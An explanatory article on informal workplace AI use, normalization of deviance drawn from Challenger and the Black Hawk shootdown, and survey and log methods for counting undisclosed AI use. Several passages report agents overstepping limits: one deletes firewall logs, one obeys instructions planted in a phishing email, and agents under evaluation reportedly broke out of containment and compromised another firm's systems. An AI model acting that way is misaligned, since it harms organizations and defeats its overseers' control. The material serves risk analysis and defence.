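# How informal AI use in organizations drifts into unsafe practice, and how to reverse it

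## What counts as informal AI use at work

Informal AI use is any use of artificial intelligence at work that the employer has not approved, recorded or assessed. Examples include a clerk drafting a letter in a free chatbot and an engineer running a home-made program that feeds company files to a language model overnight. Most informal use is routine and well meant. It deserves attention because an unexamined habit can become the accepted way of working, a process that accident researchers call normalization of deviance or practical drift.

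City government in Washington State offers an ordinary example. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of staff conversations with ChatGPT through public records requests, focusing on Everett and Bellingham. Some of the histories go back to 2023 and begin with staff testing whether ChatGPT could make slides or summarize a report. Over the next two years, staff seem to have used it more often, and they made larger requests. They asked it to make their emails kinder, write grant applications, and suggest questions about a draft ordinance protecting tenants. Planners in both cities asked it to update the comprehensive plan, which sets out a city's future development.

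AI use in Everett began with staff whom Mayor Cassie Franklin described as "early adopters" and who started of their own accord. The city paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for the four employees who asked, and other staff used the free version. In mid-2024 the IT department told staff to label AI-generated material that went out to the public for policy decisions, but they did so inconsistently. The following spring the mayor sent a congressman an unlabeled letter urging him to back a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt. Franklin could not remember whether anyone had told her this, and said she was "quite comfortable" with her team's use of AI. Nothing had visibly gone wrong. Staff often caught things the chatbot had made up, and the published plan does not appear to contain factual errors.

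AI use at work is informal if it lacks any one of approval, a record or an assessment, so the use in Everett counts whether or not anyone defied the city. Everett was still finishing its AI policy in August 2025, and the mayor's goodwill was not an assessment of what a free chatbot does with the city's text.

### Five forms

When most people picture informal AI use, they think of an employee opening ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a browser or on a phone without anyone's approval. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. They heard mostly about this kind of use, for drafting, summarizing, looking up regulations and getting help with code. Interviewees also described staff uploading less routine material, including engineering drawings and regulatory submissions.

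An employee who signs in to a chatbot with a private email address sees almost the same screen as in the business edition the employer has bought. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) singles out personal accounts because the login lies outside the company's identity systems, network monitoring and security controls. Microsoft has blurred the line somewhat by letting people with a private Microsoft 365 subscription use its Copilot assistant on work documents, even if the employer never bought them a Copilot licence (Pollock, 2025, *Copilot from personal plans can now be used on work docs*). According to Microsoft, access to the file still runs through the work account, the company's data protection continues to apply, and the IT department can audit what Copilot did. Work done with a private subscription can therefore still fall under company controls if the employee opens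 the file through a work account.

Informal use also includes using an approved tool for a purpose nobody has assessed. One of the Australian interviewees described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that no one had reviewed. Another worried that an assistant's analysis could disclose what a colleague earns. This can happen even when every access rule works, because the assistant combines pieces of information that the user may read individually into something the user was never meant to know.

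Sometimes AI use begins without the employee doing anything new, because a vendor adds an AI feature to software the company already runs and switches it on in an update. Interviewees complained to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that release notices mentioned AI in the small print and that suppliers changed the underlying model whenever they liked. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reported that the Parliament's IT department could not guarantee the safety of built-in writing assistants and similar features on members' and staff's work devices.

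Agents and scripts that nobody has listed are the hardest to find. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, usually with its user's access rights. Some agents are commercial products. Others are scripts of a few dozen lines with no installer, so an inventory of installed products misses them (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). One Australian interviewee knew of colleagues who had built their own systems for querying documents with a language model, which were discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. Otherwise the interviewees reported no hidden agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, because senior staff can report only what has reached them. Canale and Soulis also cite a vendor's study of developers' computers that found agent components outside the central inventory.

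These forms can overlap, and a home-made script may well run on a personal account. Much of this is popularly called shadow AI, which strictly means using tools or accounts that the organization has not approved. That definition includes free chatbots and private logins, but not an approved assistant used for a new purpose or a feature that the vendor turned on. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term for all of these, so their findings cover much more than unapproved tools.

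### Unapproved, unrecorded and unsafe

Shadow IT is the older name for technology that staff adopt without the IT department, and its definitions differ. *Shadow IT*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023, defines it as "unknown assets" used for business purposes. The academic definition that Canale and Soulis adopt is technology without formal approval from the IT department, which also covers tools that are known but not approved. Neither definition settles whether a tool does harm, as the NCSC acknowledges: "There might not be a risk, there might be a critical risk."

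AI use at work can be unapproved and still be on record and harmless. Seattle does not authorize its employees to use ChatGPT, but some tried it anyway, and public records requests produced their chats. *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026) reports that the chats dealt mainly with drafting emails, presentations and grant applications, and mentions no resulting damage.

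Sometimes AI use is permitted but leaves no record. Bellingham took what its IT director called a "permissive approach" to AI tools, and its mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude in office for tasks such as routine emails and proclamations. None of her chats turned up in response to the records request because she had not logged in, so the services had saved nothing. Washington law requires officials to keep most kinds of records, but Lund maintains that this work was "transitory". She says she now makes sure to log in.

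AI use can also be unsafe when the tool is permitted and fully logged. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, describes a Bellingham IT employee who gave ChatGPT the city's mapping code for tracking homeless encampments and asked for help debugging it. The city had to black out much of the chat log before releasing it, because the contents could have created security holes. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because although Bellingham permitted the chatbot, its training told staff to keep confidential information out of such tools.

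The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purer, though hypothetical, case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. An organization officially installs an agent to handle purchasing, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

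AI use also counts as informal when the employer has no rule about it. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), found that the department had no rule on when staff could use such tools, so the worker broke no specific ban on AI. Yet the court report described a doll, which the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that counted in the parents' favour. The error did not change the outcome for the child. An internal review later found signs of ChatGPT use in other case documents from the same work unit.

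### From shadow IT to agents

For most of its history, shadow IT consisted of ready-made tools that employees picked up themselves. NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* gives examples such as forwarding work emails to a personal account or running a team project on an unapproved online platform. Chatbots made this easier, since pasting text into a web page needs no installation and often no payment. But the exposure was limited, because a chatbot received only what a person chose to copy into it, and its output had no effect until a person used it.

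Agents remove much of that limit. Canale and Soulis describe the mechanism as a loop. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A tool executes it and returns the result to the model, which selects the next action. The user may see only the request and the finished job. Because the program runs under the user's login, it can reach anything that login can, including folders the user has forgotten about.

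This is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tie an agent's risk to its access rights. In another of their scenarios, an agent that installs updates can write to every part of the company's computers. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, deleting the record of network traffic. Instructions can also come from outside the company. For example, a phishing email can contain text telling an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

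Agents also leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and connections to other services. Canale and Soulis argue that these leftovers change how fast shadow IT can grow. In their model, ordinary shadow IT levels off because staff acquire tools at some rate, while a share of the tools disappears each month as people abandon them or the organization retires them. Now suppose that a fraction φ of the leftovers are themselves agentic, that each of those produces σ new items a month, and that a share δ of the whole stock disappears monthly. Once σφ exceeds δ, the stock grows exponentially, whatever the number of employees. For example, if one leftover in ten is agentic and makes one new item a month, and 5 percent of the stock disappears monthly, then σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, so the stock grows by at least 5 percent a month with no human adding to it.

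The threshold is only arithmetic, and we don't know whether any workplace has crossed it. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. There is better support for their other two premises, that agents make small tools easy to build and that agents act with the user's rights.

### Logs, data loss prevention and contracts

Usage logs record what people and programs did on a network or computer, as opposed to what people say they did. How much they reveal depends on where they come from. A network log can show that a laptop connected to ChatGPT and roughly how much data it sent, but encryption normally hides the text. It does not identify the program that opened the connection, and it misses laptops outside the company network and models that run on the laptop itself. The chat history in a user's account contains the text if the user logged in and kept the history. Victoria's child protection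 department could count the employees who had visited the ChatGPT website, but OVIC found that the department could not tell whether they had entered personal information there.

Data loss prevention software inspects the content leaving a computer, mail system or web gateway for signs of sensitive data, such as a number in the format of a payment card or a document with a confidentiality label. When it finds a match, Bello and Hastings explain, it can raise an alert, ask the employee for a justification or block the transfer. It catches only what passes through it in a form it can recognize. One of the Australian interviewees called it effective "to some extent", and another said that people can always photograph their screens.

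An enterprise contract changes who decides what happens to data after an employee enters it. When the Victorian worker typed the family's details into ChatGPT, the information went to OpenAI, which, according to OVIC, could then determine any further use or disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported in September 2026 a warning from Britain's NCSC that consumer services may store what people enter or use it to improve the product. An enterprise contract can forbid the vendor to train models on the customer's data, specify which country the servers are in, and give the employer accounts that it can audit and close. Everett's IT director gave Sanford similar reasons for moving staff to the government edition of Copilot, which runs on US servers and has safeguards to meet public agencies' security requirements.

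The terms vary by product, and some of the people Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed doubted that contractual safeguards limited what vendors did with their data. Clauses about storage or training also would not have kept the doll out of the court report.

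## How a broken rule becomes the normal way of working

The first person in a team to paste a work document into an unapproved chatbot may well hesitate. A year later the whole team may do it daily, although nobody decided that they should. Accident researchers were studying this kind of change long before chatbots existed, mostly by reconstructing disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* popularized the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

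### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The secondary ring backed up the primary one, and putty shielded both from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also required such a system to survive a single failure. The original standard, meaning the written level of safety set before any drift began, therefore allowed no burning of the rings and required a working backup.

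Vaughan found a cycle of five steps in the decisions that followed. A sign of danger appears, the organization officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies and comes back. When the next sign appears, the reviewers compare it with what they accepted last time and not with the original standard, so the limit moves even when each comparison is careful and honest.

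| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review of the next flight did not mention it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings in two joints had eroded | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed several primary rings, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
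| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and the secondary ring had eroded too | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision rested on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held the pressure. That left a margin of about 5 percent. A year later, the ring from 51-B had lost almost twice the calculated maximum, but the managers did not reconsider whether rings should burn at all. They blamed a leak test done before launch. They concluded that the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at the test pressure used, so they raised that pressure.

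Higher test pressure blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle ring damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Witnesses from both organizations told the Presidential Commission that they had known the test could blow holes in the putty.

By the end of 1982, tests had persuaded managers at NASA's Marshall center that the secondary ring, the joint's backup seal, might not seal once pressure had bent the joint open. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, and in March 1983 NASA granted a waiver from the rule requiring a backup. But managers kept relying on the secondary ring, and in February 1985 the top-level review cited "redundancy" as one reason to accept the damage from flight 51-C.

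A launch constraint was meant to hold a flight until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. In December 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although engineers were still working on a fix. When the Commission asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry on January 23 marked the problem as closed, which NASA managers later called an error. As a result, the review for Challenger's last flight did not treat the problem as an open constraint.

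### Hindsight, and what people could have known

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", because each successful flight made the next one look safer. Vaughan rejects the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, agrees with her in its *Report Volume I* (2003). Someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, but NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct.

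Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why the signs were hard to read. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Some looked weak because they arose in unusual conditions that nobody expected again, such as the record cold before 51-C. And some became so frequent that engineers took them as proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every mission had anomalies on many parts, so one more did not alarm them.

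Information was also lost as it moved up the organization. After 51-C, Thiokol's 18-page briefing named low temperature as a factor, but by the top-level review it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. An organization's layers and division of labour filter what the overseers learn, without anyone having to hide anything. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and that the question was how they defined the risk. The Commission's evidence doesn't fully support this. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

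The hindsight objection is a good reason not to call these managers reckless, but some engineers did see the danger at the time. In 1977 Leon Ray of Marshall judged that leaving the joint design unchanged was "unacceptable", and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president in writing that a joint failure could cause "loss of human life".

The day before the launch, anyone at NASA could also have seen from the flight records that ring damage was more common at lower temperatures, but nobody looked for that pattern. That night, with freezing weather forecast, managers considered the temperatures only of flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and showed no trend. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and counted damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66 degrees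 or above. Its table lists the joint temperature for Challenger's last launch as 31 degrees.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

NASA documented its departures from the rules and signed off on most of them. Practice can also move away from the rules without anyone deciding that it should. Scott Snook, who wrote a 2000 book about one such case, called this practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

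On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft were operating in the same no-fly zone, in clear weather, under the control of the same AWACS radar plane.

Snook argues that planners write rules for times when units must coordinate closely, such as when fighters and helicopters share the same sky. But the units work separately for long periods, and the rules then seem slow and pointless, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong because the units rarely depend on each other, and each local habit becomes accepted through repetition. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. When the units have to work together again, their habits do not match.

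*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, traces several such habits. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots. After entering the zone, the helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it. Their commander understood this as a safety measure, since the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' newer anti-jamming radios. The Black Hawk pilots didn't know that aircraft inside the zone were supposed to transmit a different identification code.

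On the AWACS plane, one controller normally handed an aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone. Crews skipped this step for helicopters, probably because most helicopters stayed near the edge and soon left. This saved two handovers per trip and did no visible harm until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there. When the fighter pilots reported an unknown aircraft, nobody told them it might be friendly.

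Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, had preceded the shootdown. Six months before it, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopter pilots got new radios after the shootdown. According to Leveson and colleagues, the operation had gone more than three years without an accident, and local adaptations had hidden the lack of coordination from those in charge.

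Training did little to close the gap. Eflein notes in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that in 1993 the Air Force Secretary wrote that briefings before each mission were sufficient preparation for flights in support of UN peacekeeping. Leveson and colleagues report that those briefings condensed the rules of engagement so much that some pilots did not know all the checks required before firing.

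It is debatable how much of the disaster practical drift explains. Investigators counted more than 130 mistakes, and the surviving pilots gave their accounts under threat of prosecution. Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, the missed handover is stronger evidence of drift than Snook's account suggests, because handovers were already no longer normal practice.

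### Cost, workload and tolerated violations

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general explanation for why practice so often moves towards danger. In his model, the way people work can shift within three boundaries: costs that would make the business fail, a workload greater than staff can bear, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push away from the first and employees push away from the second. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes the result as a move "toward the safety boundary".

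People at work feel pressure to save money and effort every day. They usually have no such regular reminder of the safety boundary, and an organization may learn where it lies only by crossing it. An employee with a free chatbot and a report due by five o'clock feels both pressures. Asking for approval and checking the draft against the sources take time, while the possible harm is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Rasmussen's model predicts drift toward the boundary, but not how far away the boundary is or how fast a given team is moving.

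René Amalberti, a French physician who has studied safety in aviation and medicine, added the role of supervisors. In a 2006 paper on health care, he and his colleagues described how work starts within limits set by rules and then moves past them, because the organization wants more output and staff want an easier day. For a while everyone benefits. Managers know the new practice breaks the rules but let it continue, partly because enforcing them would slow the work they are asking for. Some individuals then go further. If a ward manager has let nurses skip part of an identity check for patients they know, the manager is in a weak position to object when a nurse skips the whole check.

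Because most violations do no harm and some help, Amalberti did not conclude that organizations should eliminate all of them. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes much further. He argues that procedures never cover everything that happens, and that work goes well on most days because people adjust. The same adjustments lead to both the successes and the occasional accident, so a gap between rules and practice does not by itself show that practice is getting worse. Sidney Dekker, who wrote *Drift into Failure*, likewise sees the small steps away from the rules as reasonable to the people taking them, and written rules as often too simple for the work.

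The Black Hawk case partly supports them. The leader of an F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopters' flight schedules on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to encounter the helicopters. This made his squadron safer, but it also misled the commander of the whole operation, who flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that the F-15 pilots had them too.

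Once an organization finds that staff have departed from a procedure, it has to compare the new practice with the original standard and make sure that the people who still rely on the old procedure know it has changed. A hospital might be better off letting its nurses use a chatbot for discharge letters, but it would have a problem if the doctors who sign the letters still believed that a nurse had written every line from the patient's notes.

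### What an uneventful record can prove

In all these accounts, people draw confidence from nothing having gone wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how much confidence is justified.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle before Challenger's last flight. If every flight had the same independent chance of disaster, *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this expression equal 0.05, which is 0.117. A shuttle with about a 12 percent chance of killing its crew on each flight would therefore still have had a 5 percent chance of completing all 24 flights safely.

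For longer records, dividing 3 by the number of uneventful uses gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. An employee who has used a chatbot 200 times without trouble can rule out a failure rate above about 1.5 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 uneventful uses.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the uses are independent and equally risky. An employee who has safely drafted 200 emails with a chatbot has learned little about how safely it drafts contracts, just as 24 launches at 53 degrees and above were a poor guide to one at 31. And if the 200 uses cover only ten kinds of task, and the chatbot either always or never gets a given kind right, they amount to only ten trials, which raises the upper limit to about 26 percent.

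The calculation also assumes that people notice failures. NASA's engineers took the boosters apart after each flight and could measure the damage. A false sentence in a report may go unnoticed for years, and sending confidential text to a vendor leaves no mark on the finished document. If users notice only one failure in ten, 200 uses without a noticed failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15 percent.

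Individual experience also cannot reveal a small risk that many people share. Suppose 500 employees each use a chatbot 200 times, and it fails on average once in a thousand uses. About 410 of them will see no failure and could honestly report that the tool is safe for their work. The group as a whole should expect about 100 failures, but nobody can add these up without records.

An uneventful record still provides some evidence of safety. After 200 observed successes on similar tasks, an employee can safely rule out a one-in-ten failure rate. NASA's mistake was partly that it relied on a short record, but it also had better evidence available, because a burned O-ring revealed far more about the joint than the safe landing that followed.

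### The same steps with AI

Everett's city government went through Vaughan's steps unofficially. The chatbot made things up, which was a sign of danger, and the review consisted of someone correcting the text. No one formally accepted the risk, unless the mayor's comfort with her team's AI use counts as acceptance. Staff then made larger requests to the chatbot.

That growth fits normalization of deviance, but use could have grown in much the same way if staff had learned what the chatbot was good at, or if the chatbot had improved, as it surely did between 2023 and 2025. To tell drift from learning, an investigator has to compare current practice with the original standard, which may be hard to identify when AI use is informal. The Victorian child protection department had no rule on chatbots, but it did have older duties to protect personal information and to give the court an accurate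 account of the child's situation. Those duties applied however the worker wrote the report, so an investigator can measure AI use against them even where there is no AI policy.

The Victorian case also resembles Snook's account. Drafting with ChatGPT was a local habit that mattered little while it stayed within the work unit. Then the report went to the Children's Court, which had good reason to think that a professional had weighed each statement in it. The court relied on a way of working that had changed without its knowledge, much as the F-15 pilots relied on a rule that the helicopters were exempt from.

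The Commission could reconstruct the slide at NASA because every review left a document. Informal AI use often leaves no comparable record, so an investigator may find the present habit but not the small steps by which people came to accept it. *Living Above the Algorithm* (2026), a review of research on AI and ethics in organizations, makes the related argument that routine use can make the ethical effects of AI morally invisible. It offers a framework for studying this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

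With AI agents, a user may accept an unsafe practice by changing a setting. The user begins by approving each command before the agent runs it. After a few hundred harmless ones, the user turns on auto-approval, and the agent then acts without a person checking each action. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this kind of growing trust in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

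A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when someone may attack the system. Nobody chose when the O-rings would fail, but someone who plants instructions in an email can wait until an agent has access to something valuable. A year without incidents may therefore only mean that nobody has tried. Rehberger's reasoning is sound, but the quoted passages don't include data on how many organizations have relaxed their oversight or by how much.

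Willison wondered whether anyone would care before this sort of attack did serious and well-publicized economic damage. Agents have since caused harm outside their test environments, though not through planted instructions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment and compromised another company's production systems.

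### Four mechanisms, and how wide the evidence is

Barkett and colleagues are concerned with the companies that build AI, not with those whose staff use it. In their paper, published in September 2026, they take four mechanisms from earlier research on disasters and argue that all four now operate at the leading AI developers:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, means that those who urge caution have to prove their case, while those who want to release a product do not.
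- **False assurance from prior success** turns each release without a catastrophe into an argument for the next one.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps the concerns of safety teams from reaching, or influencing, the people who decide on releases.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves the developers to write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Their clearest example of the last mechanism is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down in rare situations. During development, the company gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each time, an assessment found the change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers. Faulty sensor data then triggered the software on two flights, in 2018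 and 2019, and both crashed.

The same mechanisms operate at an ordinary employer, in somewhat different forms. Production pressure comes from deadlines or output targets, and prior success consists of AI-assisted letters that drew no complaints. Structural secrecy arises easily where the IT department can see only that a laptop connected to ChatGPT, not what the employee used it for. Oversight is weak if the manager who should check on AI use also depends on the extra output it brings.

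However, the paper's evidence about AI developers is thin in places. It asserts that the burden of proof has shifted in the same way as at NASA, but three of the four works it cites for this date from 2018 or earlier, before any of today's leading models existed. The larger problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that its observations are consistent both with normalization of deviance and with organizations learning under difficult conditions. It suggests that the direction of successive changes to company policies could help to distinguish the two.

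Barkett and colleagues also chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so every case they studied ended badly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". Estimating how often would also require studying organizations that accepted similar departures and never had an accident, and few people investigate those. NASA is a partial example. By Vaughan's account, it accepted anomalies on many parts of every shuttle, though it grounded the fleet for some faults that clearly threatened a flight, such as a cracked fuel duct. Few of the anomalies it accepted led to disaster.

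The broadest support comes from a 2023 review in the *Journal of Safety Research* by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, which covered 33 studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. According to a summary by Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence in all five sectors it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. This makes it hard to dismiss the process as peculiar to NASA. But the review is qualitative, and its studies already applied the concept, so their agreement is less surprising than it sounds. The review also doesn't provide the missing rate of failure, and those five industries had detailed safety procedures to drift from, which many employers still lack for AI.

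## How to find and count AI use that nobody has recorded

An employer has to find its AI use before it can compare that use with any standard, and every method of finding it misses something. Staff can report what they do on their own phones, but they forget or hide some of it. A scan of their computers finds programs that nobody mentioned, but it misses what they do on their phones. It makes sense to start with the cheapest and least intrusive methods, then use logs and scans to look for what those miss.

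### Asking staff about their own use

An anonymous survey counts the people who are willing to say they use AI. It can cover uses that technical methods mostly miss, such as chatbots on private phones and approved tools used for new purposes.

Good survey questions don't require anyone to admit to unauthorized AI use. In one poll, the research organization Epoch AI asked people whether they had used AI for work in the past week and whether their job gave them access to a chatbot, with "I don't know" as a possible answer to the second question. People who used AI for work but got no chatbot from their employer probably found their own, so the two answers together give a rough count of them.

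*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a survey of eleven teams in a software organization, had no answer option for people who knew the AI policy and ignored it. One option was "Yes, and follows it", but there was no matching option for those who didn't follow it. The survey therefore could not count the group an investigator would most like to find. It also had no valid response rate, so nobody can tell whether heavy users chose not to respond.

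Small groups also make anonymity harder to protect. That survey had 98 records, or about nine per team, and in a team of nine a job title and an age bracket may be enough to identify someone. An employer should collect few personal details and report results only for large groups. If a manager traces an answer back to a person and punishes them, employees are unlikely to answer the next survey honestly.

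Even people willing to report their AI use leave some of it out. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their chatbot use with chat histories they later donated. When a use involving subjective personal questions was among a person's three most frequent, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other uses. These were not workplace chats, but the results suggest that self-reports miss some ordinary use and much more of the use that people find sensitive.

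### Why published figures run from 17 to over 80 percent

Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for health care, reported that nearly 20 percent of the health-care staff it surveyed had used an unauthorized AI tool. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gives the exact figure as 17 percent. SC Media's *Shadow AI usage pervasive* reports a much higher figure, more than 80 percent, from a study by the security vendor UpGuard.

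Three other surveys fall in between. *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (Help Net Security) describes one by the computer maker Lenovo. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents one for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. The third, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to independent because the University of Melbourne team led the design and analysis, although they worked with the consulting firm KPMG. Canale and Soulis quote this survey's figures on rule-breaking.

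| Survey | Whom it asked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 US health-care staff, half of them administrators | Had used an unauthorized AI tool | 17% |
| Lenovo, 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations | Used AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | Between a fifth and a third |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees on representative online panels in 47 countries | Had used AI in ways that broke the employer's policies | 44% |
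| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries | Had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| UpGuard, 2025 | Employees | Had used unapproved AI tools | Over 80% |

These surveys counted different things. Wolters Kluwer asked about unauthorized use, so a nurse who had never heard of a rule on AI could honestly report none. Lenovo counted use outside the IT department's governance, which may well include hers. The Melbourne figure includes people who broke a rule while using an approved tool, for instance by pasting in customer records, but excludes people whose employer has no AI policy.

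The measured share of people who use AI also depends on the period covered. In UpGuard's study, over 80 percent had used unapproved tools at some point, but only 50 percent did so regularly. Logs, which don't rely on self-reporting, show the same effect. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from a browser-security company that Akamai bought, found that 18 percent of users wrote an AI prompt in a given week, 30 percent in a month and 41 percent in a quarter.

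Writers sometimes misstate what a survey percentage measures when they repeat it. Janke gives PagerDuty's 66 percent once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn found in 2024 that 75 percent of knowledge workers used AI at work and that 78 percent of these users, or about 59 percent of all knowledge workers, brought their own tools. But *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as 78 percent of all the workers surveyed. Fierce Healthcare reached the 57 percent in its headline by adding the 17 percent who had used an unauthorized tool to the 40 percent who had encountered one. That sum is correct only if nobody belongs to both groups, but people who have used an unauthorized tool have presumably also encountered one.

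Four of the five sponsors sell technology, and an alarming figure can help them sell it. However, the lowest figure also comes from a vendor, so sponsorship can't explain the whole range. The Melbourne study is probably the most representative of employees in general. It indicates that a large minority admitted breaking their employer's AI rules around the end of 2024, but no survey of the general workforce can give the rate in a particular firm today.

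### Asking about colleagues

People may answer more freely about others than about themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, while the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. Self-reported use was therefore 30 percentage points, or a third, lower. Xia and colleagues cite this study but give a different figure, writing that reports of one's own AI use were "up to 40% lower" than reports of other people's.

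The number 40 appears in the study's abstract as a measure of how far earlier surveys of the same setting disagree. Alex Imas explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that some of those surveys put AI use at 40 percent and others at 80.

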